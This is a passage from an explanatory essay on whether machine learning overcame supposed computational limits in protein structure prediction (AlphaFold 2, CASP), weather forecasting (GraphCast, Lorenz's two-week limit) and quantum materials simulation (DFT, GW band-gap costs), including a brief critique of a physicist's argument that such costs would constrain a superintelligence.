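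Crescenzi and colleagues called their theorem "a more compelling restatement" of Levinthal's paradox. Unlike Levinthal's count of possible conformations, it rules out every efficient method that works on all sequences, assuming that P and NP differ. But it establishes very little about chains as short as real proteins. The proof encodes a network of n points in a set of H-P strings, and for ten points those strings contain more than 10⁸¹ units in total, while natural proteins have hundreds or thousands. The construction wasn't designed to be compact, so much shorter hard chains probably exist, but the theorem doesn't show how short they can be.

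Unger and Moult drew the broadest conclusions. They argued that the same barrier applies to nature as to computers, since letting every atom act at once speeds up the search only by a polynomial factor, so proteins were not guaranteed to reach their lowest-energy shape. For prediction, they concluded that no universal algorithm could find the minimum for every sequence, which is their theorem. They also concluded that programs "must in essence mimic the pathway mechanism used by proteins themselves", which is a forecast about which methods would work and goes beyond what they had proved.

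Computers were then far too slow to imitate the folding pathway. Fraenkel reported that simulating a billionth of a second of folding took about 150 hours on a mainframe. At that rate, simulating a protein that folds in one second would take about 17 million years.

Ngo and Marks were more careful, concluding that an efficient minimisation method could exist for proteins only if it exploited some property that proteins have and the artificial chains in their proof lack. They didn't predict whether anyone would find such a method.

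### Why natural proteins fold anyway

Natural proteins are a tiny and unusual sample of the possible sequences. Fraenkel suggested that natural selection might keep proteins that fold efficiently and discard the rest, so that the worst case rarely arises in cells. He noted that some synthetic proteins fail to settle into a stable shape. Levinthal asked whether a random sequence of 150 amino acids would have a unique fold and answered "Probably not". Natural proteins also limit the size of the problem. An NP-hardness result describes how the work grows as the input gets longer without limit, but according to Fraenkel, large proteins tend to fold in separate units of up to about 200 amino acids.

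Natural selection can also explain why a protein's working shape is often its most stable one. Unger and Moult proposed that mutations which stabilise the working shape tend to survive, while selection does not remove mutations that disrupt rival shapes. Over many generations, the working shape should become the one with the lowest energy, even if it wasn't at first.

Biophysicists describe the result as a funnel-shaped energy landscape. The landscape is like a map on which each point is a possible shape of the chain and the height is that shape's energy. A random sequence usually gives a rugged map with many deep, unrelated valleys, and the chain can get stuck in any of them. For a natural protein, shapes that resemble the final one tend to have lower energy, so many downhill routes lead to the same place. The energy penalty in the model of Zwanzig and colleagues produces the simplest landscape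 of this kind. The funnel describes what makes a sequence easy to fold, but explaining why cells are full of such sequences requires natural selection.

Cells also make proteins called chaperones, which keep unfinished chains from sticking together and can help misfolded ones refold. They can't be the whole explanation, because many small proteins refold in a test tube without them. Folding also sometimes goes wrong. The same prion protein sequence can fold into a normal shape or into one that forms clumps and causes fatal brain disease. Since proteins do not reliably find the lowest-energy shape for every sequence, their success is not evidence that nature solves NP-hard problems efficiently.

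### CASP

The field has an unusually good way of scoring predictions. Moult, who had just co-written one of the hardness proofs, helped found the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they are about to determine, and the organisers release only the sequences (CASP, 2026). Research groups submit predicted shapes before the answers are public, so they can't tune their methods to those answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

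The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one, finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had built a prediction program himself, gives a rough guide in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, those with the right overall layout about 50, and those with an accurate layout about 70. Scores above 90 require the details to be right as well.

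Progress came suddenly. When Unger and Moult published their proof, they wrote that nobody had reproduced any protein structure by calculation alone. The organisers of CASP, a regular blind test of structure prediction, say in their call for proteins for the 2026 round that predictors first got the overall fold of most proteins right in 2018. DeepMind entered for the first time that year, and the original AlphaFold made the best prediction for about a third of the proteins.

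### How AlphaFold 2 works

John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in 2021. Given a protein's sequence, the program searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and aligns their sequences so that corresponding amino acids share a column. This alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to compensate, so columns that vary together probably belong to amino acids that are close in space. Earlier programs, including the first AlphaFold, reduced the alignment to a table of these correlations. AlphaFold 2 uses the aligned sequences themselves, so it can identify which relatives are informative and detect patterns involving more than two positions.

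The program also keeps a table called the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of amino acids, or 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids. Each entry is a list of numbers encoding the network's estimate of the pair's relative position. A neural network updates the alignment and the table over 48 layers, using each to revise the other. Many of the updates treat three amino acids, A, B and C, as the corners of a triangle. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, and the network learns to adjust the three entries to make them consistent.

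The structure module turns the table into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them in several rounds. It then sets the angles of the side chains that stick out from the backbone. AlphaFold 2 feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process a few times.

It also estimates its own errors. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, and a separate table gives the expected error in each amino acid's position relative to every other. AlQuraishi reports that DeepMind's team could tell from these estimates that the program was doing poorly on a coronavirus protein during CASP.

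DeepMind trained the network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Training adjusted every part of the network to reduce the difference between the predicted shape and the measured one. AlphaFold 2 uses this learned approximation to predict a structure directly. It doesn't simulate folding, and it calculates and minimizes a physical energy only in an optional clean-up of the predicted structure.

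### The 2020 results

In the 14th round of CASP, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins. By AlQuraishi's figures, its median error in backbone position was 1.6 ångströms, compared with about 4 for the next best group. On some proteins the runner-up scored about 20, no better than chance, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of these were for proteins whose structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on floppy molecules, and the other three were for proteins in complexes of several chains, which the program didn't model. The organisers found that year's test proteins harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets don't explain the results.

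Specialists had been too pessimistic even without relying on the hardness proofs. After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi publicly predicted a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022. Privately, he didn't expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, and he thought reaching them might require physical simulation. Like Coulom's estimate for Go, his forecasts were an expert's extrapolations from recent progress.

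### What remains difficult

The organisers of the 2020 round declared the problem solved for single protein chains. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, agreed, though they named proteins without a fixed shape as a new frontier. AlQuraishi took a solution to mean that AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of an ordinary single chain with known relatives to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than 90% of the time.

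Predicting the structure of single protein chains has remained close to solved. According to the *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, predictors in 2024 got the fold of every test protein right, although they still had trouble with irregular regions, truncated sequences and chains that change shape when they bind to others. Predictions also cover more proteins than before. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, reported on an open atlas of structures predicted by a newer program, ESMFold2.

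Predictions of multi-protein complexes improved greatly in 2022, after researchers adapted AlphaFold 2 to them, but the CASP organisers saw signs of a plateau in 2024. The organisers describe antibodies bound to their targets as still "a major failure area" for deep learning, and they also list complexes with more than 1,000 amino acids or complicated arrangements as weak points. Users need to know which predicted complexes to trust, but AlphaFold's raw confidence scores for the contact surface are not probabilities. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) found that a standard statistical correction can convert these scores into reliable probabilities that a prediction is good enough.

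Proteins with few known relatives are another weak point. In 2020 AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 barely depended on the number of related sequences, but the organisers now list viral and parasite proteins with little evolutionary information among the critical weaknesses. The summary of *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents also predict structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately without it.

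Many proteins switch between several shapes, and some regions have no stable shape at all. A single predicted structure can't describe either properly. CASP now tests predictions of whole sets of shapes, but the experimental data for scoring them are often less detailed. It also tests predictions of RNA structure and of how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. Deep learning often falls short of experimental accuracy on binding. On RNA in 2024, it was usually no better than older methods, and both did badly without similar known structures to work from.

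AlphaFold 2 predicts the final structure of a protein chain. The order of events during folding is a separate problem, which AlQuraishi considered an open scientific question that might take five to 100 years to answer.

The 17th CASP conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among the candidate structures. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 plateau has ended. Comparing rounds is also getting harder, because the organisers now look for proteins that current programs get wrong. Their rule of thumb is that a structure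 is probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 version, can model it well.

### Were the proofs wrong?

The hardness proofs are correct, but they concern a different problem from the one AlphaFold 2 was built for. They apply to a program that must find the exact energy minimum for any sequence, including sequences designed to encode a puzzle. AlphaFold 2 only has to come close to the measured shapes of proteins that evolution has selected for folding. The input in the proofs is one sequence and a set of forces, whereas AlphaFold 2 also uses related sequences and what it learned from archived protein structures. Nobody has shown that it can find the minimum for the artificial sequences in the proofs, and its success with natural proteins is no reason to expect that it could.

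Unger and Moult's forecast about methods was wrong. AlphaFold 2 does not mimic the folding pathway, and its results in Moult's own competition showed that it didn't need to. Ngo and Marks were closer, since they had said that success would depend on something special about proteins. They had in mind physical properties such as how tightly proteins pack, but much of what AlphaFold 2 exploits is the record that evolution leaves in related sequences.

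The proofs were also a poor guide to where prediction would remain difficult. If the difficulty of minimisation were the main obstacle, one would expect failures mostly in long chains. Very large complexes fit that pattern, but viral proteins of ordinary length and antibodies can be difficult too. The parts of an antibody that bind its target arise by gene shuffling and mutation within one person's or animal's lifetime, so antibody and target have no long shared history for an alignment to reveal. This looks more like a shortage of evidence than of computing power. The two are hard to separate completely, because a program without related sequences has to rely more on the physics, which brings it closer to the problem that the proofs describe.

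In arguments about superintelligence, AlphaFold's success on proteins with rich data is weak evidence about problems where such data don't exist. An NP-hardness proof alone doesn't settle whether machines can solve those problems either. *Protein Design is NP-hard* (Pierce and Winfree, 2002) proves that choosing the best sequence for a desired shape is also NP-hard, but a designer needs only one sequence that works.

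## Which limits on weather forecasting did machine learning break?

Weather services have relied on numerical weather prediction since the 1950s. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, takes the current wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each, and solves the equations of fluid motion in short time steps to forecast the weather. People often confuse two limits on this method. One is the amount of computation required, which rises steeply as the boxes get smaller. The other is the predictability limit of about two weeks, which comes from errors in the starting data and would remain however large the computer. Since 2023, neural networks trained on past weather have beaten the best physics-based models across a wide range of standard measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation to produce each forecast, but they have not produced useful forecasts of individual days well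 beyond two weeks.

### The cost of a finer grid

Halving the distance between grid points doubles the number of points from east to west and from north to south, so the model has four times as many columns of air. It also needs twice as many time steps, because the calculation becomes unstable if waves can travel more than about one grid spacing per step. The work therefore rises by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Also halving the thickness of the model's layers raises the factor to 16.

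The German weather model ICON shows how quickly the work grows. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig compared ICON runs at several grid spacings. The coarsest had points 80 km apart and time steps of 144 seconds, and the finest had points 2.5 km apart and steps of 4.5 seconds. Going from the coarsest to the finest halves both the spacing and the time step five times and leaves the layers unchanged, so the work rises by a factor of about 8⁵, or 33,000. Halving the thickness of the layers each time as well would make the factor 16⁵, or about a million.

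A whole thunderstorm can fit inside one grid box of a global weather model, so the model represents the storm with a rough formula for its average effect. These formulas are a leading source of error, which is why forecasters want finer grids. Finer grids take more computation, but this limits only machines that forecast by solving the physical equations.

### The two-week limit

If errors always doubled at the same rate, better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely, though each extension would require more accurate measurements. Lorenz (1969) proposed a stricter limit in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. Some writers on AI treat this limit as binding even on a superintelligence. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error in a small eddy grows faster and then spreads to the next larger eddies.

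Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes 5 days to spread from weather patterns 5,000 km across to patterns 10,000 km across. Each time the size halves, multiply the time by 0.63 (this is 2^(−2/3), the ratio in the standard theory of turbulence). Errors that start in patterns 2,500 km across then need 3.1 + 5 = 8.1 days to reach the largest patterns. If the measurements are so good that the errors start at 78 km, they need 13.0 days. Starting the errors at ever smaller sizes adds ever shorter times, and the total never exceeds

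5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Perfect measurements of everything down to the size of a butterfly would extend the forecast by only half a day beyond what the 78 km measurements allowed. In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Tim Palmer and colleagues argue that Lorenz meant this finite limit when he spoke of the butterfly effect, and that ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions doesn't imply such a limit.

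The two-week figure is less certain than the mechanism behind it. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guaranteeing the decay of predictability doesn't give its rate, which has to come from models. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, whose early model of the atmosphere had errors that doubled every five days, growing about sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz's own model was very simple. The main objection to it, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a turbulence pattern that doesn't suit them. More realistic simulations have since put the limit at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 days in the tropics.

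Today's forecasts are far from this limit. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main obstacle only if forecasters cut their starting errors to about a tenth of the present size. Until then, most forecast error comes from errors that are already large at the start. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar conclusion about regional forecasts of two winter storms. A new method can therefore add days to useful forecasts without contradicting Lorenz.

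### What experts expected

Learning to forecast the weather from data also faced an intractability argument. The obvious method is to find a past day that closely resembles today and look up what followed, but the atmosphere can vary in so many independent ways that close matches almost never occur. If 20 features had to agree, each with a one-in-ten chance, a forecaster would need about 10²⁰ past days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a published estimate that skilful forecasting from data would take 10³⁰ years of records, whereas current models train on about 40 years.

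The estimate assumed a look-up table, as did the counts of Go positions. A neural network instead fits a smooth rule for how the weather changes over the next few hours, and it can apply what it learns about storms in one region to storms in another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also think the old estimates assumed faster error growth than the networks have to handle.

By 2021 the question had become more practical. That year the meteorologist Dale Durran gave a talk titled *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* about a network that forecast six variables on a grid of about 1.4 degrees, or roughly 150 km. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), a group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, gave the fullest answer in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* They thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete,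 but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs", and they gave no date.

Their general caution is hard to score because they explicitly left the final answer open, but their more specific expectations are easier to judge. They thought a learned system would probably succeed only if its designers built in some physical laws, such as the conservation of mass. This was wrong, at least for forecasts up to ten days ahead. In 2023 the Chinese network Pangu-Weather slightly outperformed the European Centre's leading physics model without such constraints, using a transformer, a kind of network that had existed since 2017. They also expected developers to need several networks, each trained on a few forecast products, but a single network now predicts the whole global state. They said that running a trained network would take little computation but that nobody could predict the overall saving.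 They were more accurate about extreme weather, warning that examples were too scarce.

Schultz and colleagues were also asking about a more ambitious system than Pangu-Weather, one that would take raw observations and return finished forecasts, replacing every core part of the process. Most leading models still replace only the middle part, the simulation.

### How a learned forecaster works

The training data come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running a physics-based model and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The model fills in the places where nobody was measuring. Most developers use the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ERA5, which covers the globe at a grid spacing of about 31 km.

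DeepMind's GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. It then feeds its prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The small version that Vonich and Hakim used has 36.7 million adjustable numbers and predicts six variables at 13 heights, plus five near the surface. DeepMind trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, adjusting those numbers to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

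Training on squared error makes long forecasts blurry. If a storm is equally likely to end up in either of two places, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is half a storm in both. GraphCast is one of the less blurry models, but its ten-day forecasts still contain about 7% less variation than the real weather. Forecasters handle the uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together represent the range of likely outcomes. Physics-based ensembles slightly alter the starting data and the model's approximate formulas for each member. DeepMind's GenCast starts each member from different random noise, which it refines into a plausible weather state 12 hours ahead, given the two previous states.

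The ensemble version of the European Centre's operational AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), adds random noise inside the network. The Centre trains it on a score that rewards a realistic spread:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The score is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where y is what happened, X and X′ are two members picked independently at random, and E means the average. Lower is better. Suppose the wind will be either 10 or 14 metres per second, with equal chances. An ensemble with one member at each value scores 2 − 1 = 1 whichever occurs, while an ensemble with both members at 12 scores 2. Training on this score therefore doesn't reward the network for averaging the two outcomes.

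*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and their relatives. These models have had lower errors than leading physics-based models for up to ten days ahead, and once trained they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The five halvings of ICON's grid would increase the computation by about the same factor. The comparison is rough because the networks run on graphics chips and similar processors, while most physics models run on ordinary ones. It also leaves out training, but training happens once, while a weather service makes new forecasts several times a day.

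### Hurricanes

Hurricanes are a harder test of the argument about how much computation forecasting requires. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, so a coarse global model can predict its path fairly well. Its strength depends on processes near the core, and forecasters had assumed that predicting strength required a very fine grid. They used separate models for path and strength.

DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both. The team trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global data and expert records of almost 5,000 past storms, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind extent were on average as good as other models' two-day forecasts. These models included the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for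 paths and HWRF, a specialised American hurricane model, for strength. A 15-day forecast takes under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, which made it practical to increase the ensemble from 50 forecasts per storm in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026.

The model does this with data spaced 28 km apart, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than the data traditional models use. If that refers to area, a physics model moving from the coarser spacing to the finer one would need ten times as many points in each horizontal direction and ten times as many time steps, or 1,000 times the computation. A version with 111 km spacing also performs well. The developers say this surprised scientists and that nobody fully understands it yet.

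Part of the explanation may be the storm records, which give the network accurate strengths that a coarse reanalysis doesn't contain. Results from the European Centre's AIFS support this. It forecast hurricane paths very well in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were worse than assuming typical values for the season. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, then added a simple learned correction that needs little compute. The corrected forecasts of wind speed and central pressure were competitive with the best operational ones from 12 hours to seven days ahead, including for storms that strengthened rapidly, so the coarse forecast evidently contained most of the information needed.

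Independent tests in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of network behind DeepMind's hurricane model gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms tested. The paper also found problems with forecasts of storm strength and with the spread of the ensembles. DeepMind's successor model reduced errors only slightly, and *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that the new model's ensembles tended to be narrower, and so more overconfident, than its predecessor's.

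In the 2026 season, up to 6 September, DeepMind's forecasts of storm paths were more accurate than those of every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. They also beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% at five days, the hurricane specialist Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. DeepMind's forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. The official forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes that would confuse people planning evacuations. DeepMind had the smallest path errors for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, but its early forecasts shifted much more than the official ones. In October, DeepMind predicted from the start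 that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

### Do learned models have a butterfly effect?

These results don't test the two-week limit, because they all concern shorter forecasts. One way to test it is to start a model several times from almost identical states and measure how fast the forecasts diverge. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) did this with Pangu-Weather. In a physics-based model with a fine grid, tiny differences grow extremely fast around thunderstorms, scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, and spread to the largest weather patterns in about two weeks. In Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, which, taken at face value, implied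 that ever better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

Selz and Craig repeated the test in 2026 on six learned models, including GraphCast and GenCast, with the starting uncertainty cut to a thousandth of its usual size. In some models, errors did not grow rapidly. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the same model ran on a different type of processor. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way, so a learned model's slow error growth is poor evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought.

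The lack of a butterfly effect may help explain why machine learning models forecast the weather so well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 identical networks on a simple artificial system, with 8 slow variables representing large weather patterns and 256 fast ones representing small eddies. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables showed something like it, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The researchers conclude that coarse training data let a network learn the average effect of small eddies without inheriting their rapid error growth.

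They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version is skilful for 9.3 days, well short of two weeks, and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. Errors in the one-hour version grow more like those in a physics model. This comparison is less clean than the artificial one because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each.

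### Forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit more directly. They took GraphCast's forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the starting data to make each forecast match what had actually happened. The adjustment uses gradient descent:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∂L/∂xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the starting state after i rounds, L is the forecast's total error over the following days, and η sets the size of each change. The derivative measures how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, and the program moves every value in the direction that reduces the error. Vonich and Hakim matched the first two days, then the first five, and so on up to 14 days, or 32 days for a subset of 61 forecasts.

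This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In the 32-day subset, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from normal conditions. Some measurable skill lasted to 33 days.

These are not forecasts, because calculating L requires the weather of the next 14 or 32 days, which nobody knows in advance. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting conditions in real time remains an open problem. The conditions would also have to be very precise. In a separate test, small errors in GraphCast eventually doubled about once a day, and 30 doublings multiply an error by about a billion. The researchers used 32-bit arithmetic for most of their runs, but it became too coarse beyond 14 days, so they switched to 64-bit.

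They still see the result as evidence about the atmosphere. If small-scale errors really destroyed all predictability within two weeks, they argue, no starting state on GraphCast's coarse grid should produce a skilful forecast of the real weather at 30 days. The adjusted values can't simply encode the answer, because the program could change only two states and had to match up to 128 later ones. The average correction also made physical sense, because it strengthened the tropical circulation, which independent evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates.

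But some of the adjustments probably compensate for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so this understates how much of the improvement carries over. Adjusting the starting state in hindsight can also produce large-scale values that happen to make up for the small eddies the model leaves out. Lorenz's limit concerns how long a forecast can last when the starting data contain small unknown errors, so finding a starting state that leads to the right outcome doesn't settle whether the limit holds.

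The disagreement is about how strongly small-scale errors affect large weather patterns. Physics-based simulations suggest a strong effect, but Vonich and Hakim think it may be weak. Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice with one small change, so both sides depend on models. Skilful forecasts of individual days, made three or four weeks in advance, would be much better evidence against the limit.

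### What learned models still need from physics

Learned forecasters avoid much of the computation that simulation requires, but they still depend on physics-based models. One such model helped to produce ERA5, and weather centres use such models to turn scattered observations into the complete starting state that a network needs. *WeatherNext 3* is now also trained on raw observations, which brings it somewhat closer to the system that Schultz and colleagues described.

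The training data also limit what the networks can learn about extremes. Schultz and colleagues worried that a decade of data would contain fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain at any given place in Germany. This mattered less than they feared, because a network can learn from similar events elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give this as one reason learned models succeed with so little data, and cite work on the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

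Events with no close precedent anywhere are harder for learned models to forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list these "gray swan" extremes among the models' known failures and suspect that the physics missing from coarse training data is partly responsible. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, which found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned models. A weather service that switched off its physics-based model would therefore save a lot of computing but risk worse warnings of the most unusual events.

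## Has machine learning got around the cost of exact quantum simulation in materials discovery?

Electrons hold materials together, and physicists have known the equation that governs them since 1926. Solving it exactly takes so much computation that computers can do it only for a small number of electrons. Researchers have always used approximations instead, and machine learning has supplied some that are faster, more accurate or both. Learned models have screened millions of hypothetical crystals for stability. But most are trained on results from older approximations and repeat their errors, and very few of the crystals they propose have become new and useful materials.

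### The exponential wall

Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists knew the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry, but that these laws led to equations too complicated to solve. So he wanted physicists to develop approximate methods that would work without too much computation.

The equation is Schrödinger's, and its solution, the wave function, gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Electrons repel each other, so a program can't just store a separate table for each one. If it divides space into K points along each dimension, one electron has K³ possible positions and N electrons have K³ᴺ joint arrangements. The repeating unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only ten points per dimension, storing its wave function takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

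Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, called this obstacle the "exponential wall" in his *Nobel Lecture* (1999). He assumed that an N-electron wave function needs p adjustable parameters for each of its 3N variables, or p³ᴺ in total, with p between 3 and 10. With p = 3, a computer that could handle a billion parameters could simulate only six electrons. A hundred electrons would need 3³⁰⁰ parameters, or about 10¹⁴³. Kohn rounded this to 10¹⁵⁰ because only the logarithm of such an estimate is very meaningful. He wrote that he could not foresee an advance in computer science that would make that many parameters manageable.

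Kohn's argument counts parameters, and one of his own examples shows how far such a count can overestimate the number needed. For the hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons, the same reasoning gives between 100 and 100,000 parameters. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used only 13 to calculate a binding energy of 4.70 electronvolts, and the measured value is 4.75. Kohn knew that symmetry and chemical insight could reduce the count, and he limited his conclusion to traditional wave-function methods. He thought clever versions of these might reach about 20 electrons.

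### Density functional theory

Chemists rarely need the wave function. In 1964 Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved that for a system in its lowest-energy state, the electron density determines all the other properties. The density is the average number of electrons around each point in space, so it depends on three variables however many electrons there are. On the ten-point grid, describing the density takes 1,000 numbers, compared with 10⁸⁴ for the wave function.

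Kohn and Lu Sham turned this theorem into a practical method, density functional theory (DFT), the following year. They wrote the energy as

E = T + V + U + X.

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they didn't interact, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the electron cloud. X, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else, including the effects of electrons avoiding one another. A program starts from a guessed density, calculates the average forces on an electron, solves a separate equation for each electron, and adds up the results to get a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing. The work grows roughly as N³.

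DFT would be exact if X were known exactly, but nobody has a usable exact formula for it. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), gives each point the value X would have in a uniform gas of electrons with the same density as at that point. According to Kohn, LDA bond lengths are accurate to about 1% and binding energies to within 10 or 20%. Researchers have since devised hundreds of other approximate formulas for X, known as functionals.

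So DFT concentrates the difficulty in one term without removing it. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved a precise version of this in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007). They showed that an efficient and accurate formula for this term, which has the same form for all materials, would make every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, solvable in polynomial time. Like the hardness proofs for protein folding, this is a worst-case result. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) cautions that such proofs encode the hard problem in specially arranged magnetic fields, and that a worst-case theorem gives no "indication of the distance from the wall".

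### The band gap as a test case

A solid's band gap is the range of energies its electrons cannot have, between the highest they fill and the lowest they leave empty. It determines whether the material is a metal, a semiconductor or an insulator. Solar cells work best with a gap slightly above 1 eV, while gallium nitride's gap of 3.5 eV suits blue lasers (Russo 2026).

Ordinary DFT predicts band gaps poorly. Scuseria (2026), in *Perspective*, gives 0.6 eV for silicon with a popular functional called PBE, against a measured 1.17 eV, and 0.7 eV for zinc oxide, against 3.4 eV. Even an exact X would not fully fix this, because the usual way of reading the gap off the equations would still not give the exact value. A method called GW, which needs more computation, starts from a DFT calculation and corrects it by calculating how the surrounding electrons respond when an electron enters or leaves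 the material.

In 2023 a computational physicist used band gap calculations to argue that some tasks would be impossible even for a superintelligence, including steps in certain imagined AI takeovers. Suppose that a 128-core computer needs one minute for a DFT calculation on 100 electrons, and that for N electrons DFT takes N³ steps and GW takes N⁴ steps of the same length. The running times are as follows.

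| Electrons | DFT (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The arithmetic is right, but the physicist's example of titanium dioxide wrongly gives its repeating unit 1,000 electrons. In rutile, its common form, the unit has 76 electrons, 22 from each of two titanium atoms and eight from each of four oxygen atoms. Storing the exact wave function would still be impossible, since it would take 10²²⁸ numbers instead of 10³⁰⁰⁰. But GW would take only about half an hour on the assumptions behind the table.

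The larger error is in the last column, because GW did not have to take N⁴ steps. *Towards GW Calculations on Thousands of Atoms* (Wilhelm, Golze and colleagues, 2021) had already described a version in which the number of steps grows as N² to N³. *GPU Acceleration of Large-Scale Full-Frequency GW Calculations* (Yu and Govoni, 2022) reported calculations on systems of up to 10,368 electrons, though these needed a supercomputer with thousands of graphics processors.

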